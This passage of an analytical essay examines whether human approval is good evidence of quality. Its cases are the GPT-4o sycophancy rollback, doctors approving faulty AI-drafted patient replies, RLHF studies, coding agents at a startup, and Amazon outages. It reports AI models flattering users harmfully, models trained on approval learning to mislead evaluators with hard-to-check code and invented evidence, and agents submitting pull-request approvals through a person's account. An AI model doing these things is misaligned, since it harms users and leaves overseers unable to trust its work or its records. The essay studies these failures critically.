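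Like Cursor's A/B test of Composer, the trial wasn't independent of the training, because it relied partly on the kind of rating OpenAI had rewarded. Although the trial was structured as a staged release, its monitoring would have counted flattery that pleased users as a success.

### The release and its reversal

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. In the release notes, it described "subtle changes" that would make the model more proactive. By Sunday, the company had concluded from complaints and internal monitoring that something was wrong. That night it reduced the flattery without retraining the model by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

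Some of the flattery was merely silly. When a user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a more dangerous example from Bloomberg. A user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Nobody has published an estimate of how many people were harmed, but according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a rare harm could have affected many of them. Restoring the old model couldn't undo what people had already done on the updated model's advice.

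The reversal was also incomplete. OpenAI returned to a version from late March, known internally as GG, and described its behaviour as more balanced. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

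They also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of those people were hospitalized and three died. These cases can't be attributed to the April update, which was in general use for only a few days, and a crisis during a conversation doesn't prove that the chatbot caused it. But they are a reason to doubt that GG was safe to return to. A team that relies on rolling back updates to limit harm also needs evidence about the older version.

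### Three separate causes

No automated check before release measured sycophancy. The Model Spec already discouraged it, and OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work wasn't part of the release process. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, so OpenAI could have had one. Good results on mathematics and coding provided almost no evidence about sycophancy, because a model can solve equations equally well whether or not it flatters people.

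Users also liked some answers that weren't in their interests. A person asking whether to quit a job may enjoy hearing that the plan is brilliant and only later find out it wasn't. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and promised to give more to long-term satisfaction. This would help with bad advice that users come to regret, but less with dependence, because dependent users can stay satisfied and keep coming back. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may use it more, but either way frequent use isn't good evidence of benefit.

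The experts had doubts about the update but could not block it, because only safety evaluations could stop a release and OpenAI treated personality as a quality issue. Willison (2025) considered OpenAI's biggest mistake to be trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the experts.

Correcting any one of these causes might have prevented the release. A sycophancy test would have detected this fault most consistently, but it can't detect a new kind of fault. Expert testers can notice faults that nobody has thought to measure, which is the best reason to let them block a release.

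Like METR's maintainers, they will also object to some good work. In the invented example, they object to twice as many sound updates as sycophantic ones. So an objection is a better reason to delay a release than to cancel it. The team can use the delay to design a test for the suspected problem, for instance by asking both versions to assess the same bad business plans. A delay of a few days does little harm when the existing model still works.

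### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to consider blocking a launch over problems with personality, deception, reliability or hallucination (stating false things as fact), even if the evidence is qualitative and A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before release, give more weight to expert testing, sometimes invite volunteers to try a model early, and announce even subtle updates with their known limitations.

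OpenAI did start measuring sycophancy. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published with the model that replaced GPT-4o in August, gives sycophancy scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for standard GPT-5, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so GPT-5 may have learned partly to satisfy the scoring method. The A/B figures are somewhat stronger evidence because they come from real conversations, though OpenAI doesn't explain how it judged them.

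In the related area of mental health, psychiatrists at Stanford University and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found that GPT-5 detected problems better than GPT-4o but missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. In October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 again with help from more than 170 mental health experts and added new evaluations.

OpenAI's release notes now mention small changes of style, but the notes for the chat models' style updates in February, March and May 2026 list no known limitations. In March, OpenAI announced a reduction in teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…", which invite the user to keep talking. Whatever their cause, these phrases had reached users despite the new process.

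Monitoring after release has worked at least once. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, in under a week after automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags. There is less evidence that experts can now stop a release. The release notes from May 2025 to May 2026 don't mention any update that OpenAI held back because of experts' doubts, though it may see no reason to announce updates it doesn't release.

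OpenAI made a decision similar to the GPT-4o one in August 2026. *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports tests in simulated long conversations with difficult users. On self-harm, 90.1% of the new model's responses complied with policy, compared with 96.7% for the model it replaced, so violations were three times as frequent. OpenAI released the new model anyway, noting that online experiments had shown no increase in undesirable responses, and promised to investigate why the two results differed.

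This decision had a better basis than the 2025 decision because the online experiments measured harmful responses as well as whether users were pleased. The simulations were also deliberately harder than ordinary use. But live experiments can easily miss rare harms. If a dangerous response occurs on average once in 100,000 conversations, an experiment with 100,000 conversations has about a 37% chance of containing none. The document has sections on mental health and emotional reliance but none on sycophancy, so readers can't tell whether the new model passed the kind of test that OpenAI promised in 2025.

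OpenAI now blocks models over some kinds of behaviour. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment evaluations that Astra had to pass before staff could use it widely. These evaluations test whether a model stays within its authorised limits. OpenAI introduced them because of Astra's hacking ability, which is a more obvious danger than flattery.

Commercial pressure works in the other direction. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The company could pursue that goal by making its product more useful or more flattering.

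### When users fought to keep GPT-4o

Many users objected when GPT-5, a less sycophantic model that handled crises better, replaced GPT-4o, which suggests that approval is not reliable evidence of benefit. After the change on 7 August 2025, thousands protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option within days. The protests grew again when OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Fortune (2026) quotes a user who wrote that other models could say "I love you", but "Only GPT‑4o made me feel it".

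That comment is strong evidence of attachment but only weak evidence of benefit, since a model could produce the same feeling while giving bad advice. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the protests as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational assessment of lost capability, and cites a researcher who considered the attachment a safety concern. But if attachment always counts against a model, user approval could never count in its favour, even when users have good reasons for it.

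Many of the protesters gave reasons. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 posts from the first days of the protest. About 13% described dependence on GPT-4o for work and 27% described emotional attachment, with some describing both. One user had built a creative business around the model and lost access to it without notice. Others found GPT-5 less creative, and a sycophancy score doesn't measure that kind of quality.

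*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) used an AI model to sort a larger set of 61,846 posts. Of the 22,879 that gave an explicit reason, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% the model's style or the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equivalent alternative. A post could count under two reasons. Neither study can show how most users felt, because people who were content with GPT-5 had little reason to use the hashtag. Wu's posts also came from only 6,270 accounts, an average of almost ten each.

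These preferences can deserve respect even if they don't prove that GPT-4o was good for people. Adults make many choices that others consider unwise, and users know things about their own work and circumstances that OpenAI doesn't. Suddenly losing a familiar tool is also a harm in itself, even if the replacement is better. Wu argues that a company should therefore consider users' experience when it decides how to replace a model. OpenAI partly did so. It gave two weeks' notice of the retirement, and OpenAI (2026) says that feedback from GPT-4o's supporters led the company to add controls for warmth and enthusiasm to later models.

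The company also said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that means 0.1% of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in late 2025, it is 800,000 people. Such a low share is a reason to stop paying for the model's upkeep, but it isn't evidence that those users gained little from it.

Small percentages also matter when counting the users who may be at risk. Altman estimated that "way under" 1% of users had unhealthy relationships with ChatGPT, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI's analysis after GPT-5's release found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people. Offering a warm, agreeable style as an option that informed adults can choose therefore requires less evidence than making it the default for everyone, including vulnerable people who never asked for it.

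Even for the optional version, OpenAI could have gathered better evidence than ratings and protests. It had already followed people for a month in a study with MIT. In a similar trial, it could have randomly assigned willing GPT-4o users to keep the model or move to its successor, then compared their work, loneliness and decisions.

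## Doctors approving AI-drafted replies that contain errors

People who liked GPT-4o's answers often couldn't tell whether the advice was sound. Doctors are trained to judge medical advice, so their approval should be much better evidence, and many hospitals depend on it. According to Biro and Ratwani's *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*, primary care doctors receive almost 50 electronic messages a day from patients, and AI systems now draft many of the replies. The doctor reads the draft, edits it if necessary and sends it.

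### A simulation with four faulty drafts

Joshua Biro and colleagues tested this kind of approval in a simulation that *npj Digital Medicine* published in 2025. They gave 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore–Washington area 18 messages from fictitious patients, each with an AI-drafted reply. Fourteen drafts were sound. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors in the other four:

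- a misspelt medication name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that blamed a stomach bug for a child's symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes

Each error was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that doctors missed 66.6% of the errors on average. Only one doctor corrected all four drafts, and between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. Only five caught the ketoacidosis error, so the danger to the child doesn't seem to have made it easier to notice.

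Afterwards, 95% of the 20 doctors called the drafts helpful, 90% trusted them, 80% agreed that they reduced cognitive workload and 75% considered them safe to use. Only one doctor had caught every error, so at least 14 of the 15 who considered the drafts safe had sent a patient a reply containing an error. A hospital that surveyed its doctors about the tool would have received a misleading answer.

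The study is small. If 13 of 20 doctors miss an error, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 41% to 85%, and four errors can't represent everything that goes wrong in a draft. But even a 41% miss rate would be poor for a final check.

### How much an unedited approval is worth

The doctors sent faulty drafts unedited about 40% of the time, which is the middle of the reported range. The likelihood ratio of an unedited approval also depends on how often they sent sound drafts unedited. That share has to be assumed, so the table shows results for four values. It also shows the chance that an approved draft is faulty, first with the simulation's error rate (4 of 18) and then with an invented rate of 5%.

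| Sound drafts sent unedited (assumed) | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a fault, starting from 22% | Chance of a fault, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.0 | 22.2% | 5.0% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 16.0% | 3.4% |
| 80% | 2.0 | 12.5% | 2.6% |
| 100% | 2.5 | 10.3% | 2.1% |

The last row is an upper limit because it assumes doctors sent every sound draft unedited. An unedited approval therefore multiplied the odds that a draft was sound by at most 2.5, or 2.9 if doctors sent only 35% of the faulty drafts unedited. The ratio for the hypothetical bug-fix reviewer was 3.5. The doctors' real ratio was probably well below the limit, since they also edit sound drafts to change the tone or add a detail.

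If 5% of drafts are faulty, the odds that an approved draft is sound are at most 47.5 to 1. If a wrong reply could do a hundred times as much harm as a sound one does good, the promotion rule requires odds of 100 to 1. A reply that misses a child's ketoacidosis could easily be that harmful compared with the benefit of a sound draft, which saves a minute or two.

Doctors often edited a faulty draft without correcting the error. Out of every 100 times a doctor received a faulty draft, the doctor sent it untouched about 40 times, corrected the error about 33 times, and changed something else but left the error about 27 times. So about 45% of the edited replies still contained the error. A hospital that treated every edit as proof of a careful check would overestimate how many errors its doctors were catching.

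### Automation bias

Biro and Ratwani suggest several explanations, including automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's suggestion over one's own checking. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured this bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

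Training in the use of AI doesn't remove the problem. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the design of a trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. One group received correct advice on all six cases, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three. The second group's diagnostic score was 14 points lower after adjustment. If the whole loss came from the three flawed cases, the score on those cases was about 28 points lower on average.

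That comparison can't show whether bad advice misled the doctors or they just missed out on good advice, because every doctor in the trial could consult ChatGPT. A study of 223 healthcare professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, found that they were less accurate with wrong AI recommendations than with no AI, which suggests that bad advice does mislead people.

Automation bias gets worse when errors are rare. After reading dozens of sound drafts, a doctor learns that careful checking seldom finds an error, and pays less attention. Psychologists call this automation complacency, and Biro's team thought it might explain their result, since most of their drafts were sound. Suppose a better model cuts the share of faulty drafts from 20% to 5%, but doctors now approve 80% of the faulty drafts instead of 50%. Approved faulty drafts fall from 10% of all drafts to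 4%, so patients are still better off. But an approval now multiplies the odds that a draft is sound by at most 1.25, down from 2, so the hospital is relying almost entirely on the model.

Fluent text probably also makes errors harder to catch. Readers often notice a mistake because a sentence is clumsy or contradicts itself, and modern models seldom write such sentences. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats this as a plausible concern that the studies it reviewed had not tested directly. Better evidence supports a related effect, that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify. Checking a drafted reply can mean opening the patient's record and thinking through the diagnosis again, which takes most of the time the draft was meant to save.

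### Models that learned to win approval

Training can also make a model's errors harder to catch. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on human approval. The study used two tasks with known right answers. In one, the model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and evaluators had three minutes to judge the answer. In the other, the model wrote a program, and evaluators with Python experience had ten minutes to test it.

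For the questions, the researchers trained the model on predicted human approval, using either judgments of similar arguments or general preferences between chatbots' answers. They had too few human judgments of programs to do the same for programming. In a pilot, evaluators had usually written two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available.

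| Task and training signal | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more of the trained models' work in all three cases, although the models had barely become more accurate. For programs, the highest possible likelihood ratio of an approval fell from 3.4 to 2.1. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so the drop wasn't due to less effort. The model had learned to write programs that were hard to follow but passed simple tests, so evaluators who couldn't understand the code relied on those tests. On the questions, the model made more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing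 evidence.

When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead of human approval, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. This suggests that the approval signal had caused the misleading behavior. But the models were small by today's standards and the evaluators worked under tight time limits, so the percentages may not apply to current systems.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared how much several misleading techniques harmed people's decisions before and after RLHF. Paltering (misleading someone with selectively true statements) became more harmful, while vague wording became less misleading. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions under which people's preferences bias the reward and change the model's behaviour. These results are consistent with Wen's, but neither paper measures how often evaluators accept wrong answers.

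Paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements, is a particular danger in replies to patients. For example, a message can describe stomach viruses accurately when it should have told a parent to take their child to hospital.

### Trials of remedies

Biro and Ratwani propose that software highlight critical parts of a draft, such as medication names, so that doctors verify them. Highlighting might have exposed the misspelt drug, but it wouldn't have helped with the ketoacidosis, because the draft didn't mention it.

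A tool called CARE highlights unsupported sentences in an AI-written medical summary, as well as important sentences in the original record that the summary seems to have left out. In *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians carried out 75 reviews, about half of them with the highlights. They identified 79.0% of omissions with the highlights and 50.4% without them, and the highlights did not make reviews take longer.

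That gain is smaller than it looks, because the 79.0% includes omissions that CARE highlighted and the clinician ignored. The share that clinicians marked themselves rose only from 50.4% to 60.3%, which could be due to chance. An automated assessment of the edited summaries found that clinicians had fixed about as many omissions without CARE as with it. Only 17.7% of CARE's omission flags were correct by the study's standard, so the clinicians had good reason to ignore many of them. The clinicians were co-authors of the paper.

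A warning about the whole answer may work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors diagnosed six cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light rating averaged across three AI models from different families. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

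This is the best evidence so far that a remedy changes doctors' judgment. But the doctors saw both cues together, so the trial can't show which one helped. The design may also have favoured the traffic light, because the researchers inserted the errors into ChatGPT's advice and the other models were not especially likely to make the same ones. Those models might well share an error that ChatGPT made by itself.

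Automated checks could also catch faulty drafts before a doctor reads them. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes a check built at Stanford that compares a draft with up to five replies clinicians had sent to similar messages. On 100 messages, the check found 57.8% of the specific errors a doctor had identified, up from 29.4% without the past replies. But 56% of the errors it reported were not among those the doctor had found. The study relied on one doctor's labels and didn't test whether the warnings would improve other doctors' decisions.

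Automated checks have particular trouble detecting missing information. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) removed single facts from clinical notes. AI judges scored the complete and incomplete notes separately, each alongside the consultation transcript, and the researchers measured how often the incomplete note scored lower. The judges reached only 0.50 to 0.63, where 0.5 is guessing, compared with 0.79 to 0.94 when the researchers had added or changed something. Rewording the question didn't help much. A better method was to have a model list the facts established in the consultation and then look for each one in the note.

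That method flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the complete ones. A flag therefore multiplies the odds of an omission by about 9, so it is well worth a doctor's attention. But the absence of a flag multiplies the odds that a note is complete by only 1.3, which gives a doctor very little reason to check less carefully. On notes from commercial products, the method flagged 51.7% of those with a verified omission and 22.4% of those in which earlier checks had found no error, so a flag on these notes multiplied the odds by only about 2.3.

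### Whether doctors do better in real practice

Doctors in a simulation may be less careful than usual because they can't harm anyone and don't know the patients, but knowing that researchers are watching may make them more careful. It is therefore hard to say whether Biro's figures are too high or too low.

Doctors are choosier in practice than the simulation might suggest. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 professionals at a New York health system used only 19.4% of AI drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* likewise reports that use was low in live pilots and that clinicians needed to edit nearly every draft before sending it. It also found that measured time savings were inconsistent, even though many clinicians felt less burdened. But doctors may discard a draft because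 it is too long or doesn't sound like them, so low use isn't evidence that they catch dangerous errors.

Some studies of other medical work do show effective review. *For the record*, a review of AI-assisted documentation, cites a reduction in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked speech-recognition notes. Misheard words are often easier to notice than a wrong diagnosis in a plausible reply, because they make the sentence visibly wrong. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists overseeing an AI system usually identified its hallucinations, and they reported clinically significant ones in 6.5% of its responses. That figure excludes any they didn't notice.

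Experts miss many omissions even without the pressure of a busy clinic. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which twelve radiologists looked for words missing from reports. They caught 61.8% on average, but individual results ranged from 42% to 92%, so one doctor's approval can be much stronger evidence than another's.

A hospital could measure how often its doctors approve drafts that contain errors by occasionally adding a draft with a known error to their normal work, and blocking it if a doctor tried to send it. Two hundred such drafts would be enough to estimate the approval rate to within about seven percentage points. Doctors who expected planted errors would also have a reason to keep looking, which might counteract complacency, though the trials described here didn't test this. The errors would have to vary enough that doctors didn't learn to recognise the planted ones.

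## What a recorded approval shows at a fintech startup and at Amazon

In the hospital simulation, researchers knew that a doctor had approved each draft, but a company whose AI agents work through employees' accounts may not know whether a person approved a change. GitHub records the account, the version of the code and the time of each pull request approval. Auditors usually take this record as evidence that a second person examined the change. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a company where the record often isn't enough to show that.

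### Approvals without a known decider at Bashi AI

Adam Manji is the technical lead of Bashi AI, a London startup whose software helps credit funds assess borrowers using confidential financial documents. Clients wanted to know how the company protected those documents, so it was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, an outside examination of its controls over systems and data. Under SOC 2, a company should authorise, test and approve changes, but a second person doesn't have to review them. Bashi chose to offer such reviews as its evidence.

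The engineering team consisted of Manji, two other engineers and many sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Manji linked agents to 657 of the 786 pull requests the team merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026. The agents had no GitHub accounts of their own. They opened, approved and merged pull requests through the accounts of the people who ran them.

From 3 October, the team enforced a rule that a change could enter the main version of the product only if an account other than the author's had approved it and a required test run had passed. Manji later checked GitHub's records for the 263 changes merged under the rule, excluding routine updates by a bot, and found that all of them met both conditions. But for 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from Manji's account, and saved transcripts show that an agent submitted each of those approvals. In 57 of those 71,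 the change itself also showed signs of an agent's work.

These figures don't prove that nobody looked at the 71 changes. Manji made some of the decisions that agents submitted and left others to agents with instructions to review the work critically, but nobody recorded which were which. The transcripts show an agent issuing the approval command, which is the same whether the agent is passing on a person's decision or acting on its own.

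An approval is much weaker evidence when we don't know who decided. In the earlier invented example, 1,330 good bug fixes and 240 bad ones passed the tests. Suppose a person decides on half of them, accepting 70% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones, while an agent approves the other half simply because they passed. Together they approve 85% of the good fixes and 60% of the bad ones, so an approval has a likelihood ratio of only 1.4. Most of the approved bad fixes come through the agent. The chance that an approved fix is bad is 11.3%, compared with 4.9% if the person decides on all of them.

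Bashi's agents reviewed the code and checked the test results, so their approvals were probably stronger evidence than the agent's in this example, though nobody has measured by how much. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 changes had reached customers, and Manji expects an auditor to treat the approvals of these changes as the technical lead's own.

The other 192 changes had an approval from an engineer's account, but Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' machines to confirm that they reviewed the changes without AI. One engineer reported using agents to read the code, run the tests and draft the review, then checking their findings and deciding what to post. But someone who checks an agent's findings can easily miss whatever the agent missed, and automation bias adds to the risk.

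### What an approval leaves out

Even when a person has clearly made the decision, the record can omit part of it. On 16 October, an engineer approved two agent-built changes on the condition that somebody correct a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the correction.

The number of approvals can also overstate the amount of review. On protected branches, Bashi's settings cancelled an approval if the code changed afterwards. Between 28 September and 16 October, this happened to 106 approvals on 84 pull requests, and reviewers approved all but one of those pull requests again before the merge. In 29 of the 106 cases, the change only brought in finished work from elsewhere in the product. The engineer who used review agents said that re-approving unchanged work took almost no effort.

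Records of automated checks can be wrong too. On 1 October, a script read a summary of the test results instead of the result of the required test, and the team's log listed four merges as having passed. The test had failed on three of them and hadn't started on the fourth.

Manji asked the two engineers when their reviews had made a difference. Both said it was when they tested a change against something outside the diff, the display of added and deleted lines that a reviewer normally reads. One had run a new test five times and seen it fail three times, although the automated run had passed. A test that fails three times in five still passes a single run 40% of the time, so the one pass was weak evidence. The other engineer mentioned trying boundary values, the inputs at the edge of what a program should accept. Both thought they had added little when they only read the diff or confirmed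 what the tests had already shown.

Two people's recollections can't establish how often review helps, and they may have been less critical because Manji is their manager. But their answers agree with the case for independent evidence.

Manji's main proposal is to record who decided separately from who acted:

- Each agent would have its own account, and only approvals from listed people would satisfy the rule.
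- The record would identify the agent session behind each action and the person whose decision it carried out. Because an agent could write such a note itself, the person would confirm the decision through an account that no agent can use.
- A reviewer with a condition would request changes instead of approving.
- Only people could alter the settings that protect the main version.
- The team would state what an approval means. For one of Bashi's engineers, it meant having checked the agents' findings and accepted the change, but not having read every line.

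Most of these ideas are untested. Bashi had put one of the eight items on Manji's checklist into practice during the study. Three days after the study ended, agents were still using Manji's account. Separate accounts for agents would at least show whether a person gave an approval, though not how carefully that person reviewed the work. The evidence also comes from one small company over two weeks of enforcement, and no auditor has assessed it. The person who directed the agents wrote the paper.

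### What reviewers want before they accept a change

Platform records don't show what convinces a reviewer, so researchers at the University of Saskatchewan surveyed practitioners and published the results in October 2026 in two papers, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* and *Plausible Is Not Enough*. Both papers describe 239 practitioners from 31 countries and give the same figures for experience and excluded responses. They almost certainly report different parts of one survey, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

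The researchers recruited people through GitHub projects and LinkedIn. About 78% of the respondents had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Each respondent answered matching questions about human-written and AI-written changes, so differences between groups of people can't explain the results.

The table, from *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, gives the share who were "likely" or "very likely" to accept a change without further explanation once it had passed its automated checks:

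| Type of change | Risk level | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor cleanup | Low | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | Low | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| Added tests | Low | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Refactoring | Medium | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance | Medium | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Concurrency (tasks running at once) | High | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| Login and security code | High | 8.4% | 5.4% |
| Complex new features | High | 11.7% | 7.5% |

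The type of change mattered more than whether a human or an AI wrote it. In keeping with the promotion rule, willingness to accept human-written work fell from 86% for cleanup to 8% for security code, while AI authorship lowered it by at most 33 percentage points.

AI authorship made the most difference for refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does. Tests may not cover all the behaviour the change should preserve, so a reviewer has to rely partly on the author's assurance. Opinion on human-written refactoring was also evenly split, so a modest loss of confidence could change many answers. For high-risk changes, hardly anyone would accept either human-written or AI-written code without an explanation, so acceptance had little room to fall.

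These gaps probably overstate the effect of authorship, because the question about human-written changes always came first and the wording of the AI version put more emphasis on human explanation. The researchers therefore treat the gaps as upper bounds.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* reports what most often convinces reviewers that they have checked a change enough to approve it. For human-written changes, 41.0% chose tests of the risky behaviour and 28.5% chose their own reasoning through the critical cases. For AI-written changes, 23.8% chose tests and 55.2% chose their own reasoning. However, more respondents run or inspect tests to check difficult logic in AI-written changes (65.0%) than in human-written ones (52.1%). They used tests to investigate AI-written code but were less willing to rely on passing tests when approving it.

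Respondents were also stricter with AI-written changes when they couldn't verify part of a change in the time available. In that situation, 43.9% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. 5.5% would approve an AI-written change and note the doubt, compared with 19.8% for a human-written one. Few would typically ask another reviewer (16.5% for AI-written changes and 11.0% for human-written ones), and that difference could be due to chance.

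Unclear ownership would also make 29.3% of respondents stop reviewing an AI-written change, twice the share for a human-written one. About a third wanted the submitter of AI-written code to declare that they could explain and maintain it, compared with a sixth for human-written code. But about 13% wanted a named maintenance owner in both cases. Respondents apparently wanted someone who understood the code, which naming an owner didn't ensure.

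These answers describe what reviewers think they do. The same paper cites an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept revisions labelled as human-written or AI-written. The label had no clear effect on their decisions, but they were more likely to accept incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Reviewers may say in a questionnaire that they need better evidence for AI-written code than they actually require when reviewing a change.

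### Amazon's outages

Amazon's online shop had four serious failures in one week in early March 2026, according to the Financial Times, as cited in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). Internal documents obtained by Business Insider describe the two largest, according to NDTV's *Amazon Announces 90-Day Code Safety Reset Amid AI-Related Outages*. On 2 March, a fault showed customers wrong delivery times at checkout and caused about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. On 5 March, an outage led to the loss of another 6.3 million orders. The Financial Times's *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reports that the site and app were down for nearly six hours, which Amazon attributed to a faulty software deployment.

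There is less public detail about the shop's failures in late 2025. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the shop's infrastructure, told staff that the trend had begun in the third quarter of that year. But the best-known Amazon failures of those months affected Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business:

- In October, an AWS outage disrupted Reddit, Fortnite and many other services. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* points out that the cause was a fault in the domain name system, which translates web addresses, and not an AI tool.
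- In December, an AWS service failed for 13 hours after engineers let Amazon's coding tool Kiro make changes, according to Techzine's *Amazon calls engineers together after AI-related outages*. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls. In a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down*, it described the interruption as brief and limited to a cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions.

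The accounts of the retail failures conflict most over AI's role. Roytburg reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of a document for a 10 March meeting at which Treadwell's team discussed the outages. The first version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in incidents since the third quarter of 2025, but the reference was deleted before the meeting. Amazon responded that only one of the incidents under review had involved AI tools and that none had involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed wrong advice that an AI tool took from an outdated internal wiki. This was presumably the 2 March failure, which the internal documents linked to Amazon's AI assistant, Q.

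The two accounts are partly compatible. An engineer who acts on an AI tool's advice has made an AI-assisted change, even if no AI system wrote any code. The deleted reference also covered several months of incidents, while Amazon's statement covered about a week. But Amazon also called the cause of the one incident "unrelated to AI", which is hard to reconcile with its own description of the bad advice. Amazon seems to argue that its systems should have contained an engineer's mistake, whatever its source. That is a fair point about limiting the loss, but the tool's advice still contributed to the mistake.

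Amazon also says it has seen no compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools. But *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* quotes The Register's observation that the company has published no data that outsiders could use to check this. They would need the number of incidents per change, with and without AI tools. One AI-related incident out of four would look bad if engineers used AI for a tenth of their changes, but not if they used it for half. Four incidents are also too few to settle the question.

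### The approvals that Amazon added

The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers at Amazon would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, but Amazon denied this in its own statement and to Fortune (2026).

The evidence is better for a temporary rule that applied whether or not engineers used AI. According to the internal documents, Amazon began a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems whose failure could directly affect customers. Two people had to review each change. Engineers also had to use a formal documentation and approval tool and an automated system that applied Amazon's central reliability rules. Treadwell described the approach to staff as "controlled friction". Amazon's denial concerned approval requirements for engineers using AI tools, so it doesn't contradict a rule covering everyone who changes those systems.

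The version of the rule for AI-assisted changes would send a trivial AI-written edit to a senior engineer while leaving a dangerous human-written one to ordinary review. The 90-day rule set the required evidence by risk level, which makes more sense when a bad change could lose millions of orders.

### Whether another signature adds evidence

An extra approval might have made little difference to the larger March failure. According to the internal documents, the outage of 5 March was caused by a change that went live without the formal documentation and approval process. Making the approval tool compulsory probably mattered more than adding a reviewer, because a two-reviewer rule doesn't help if a change can skip review.

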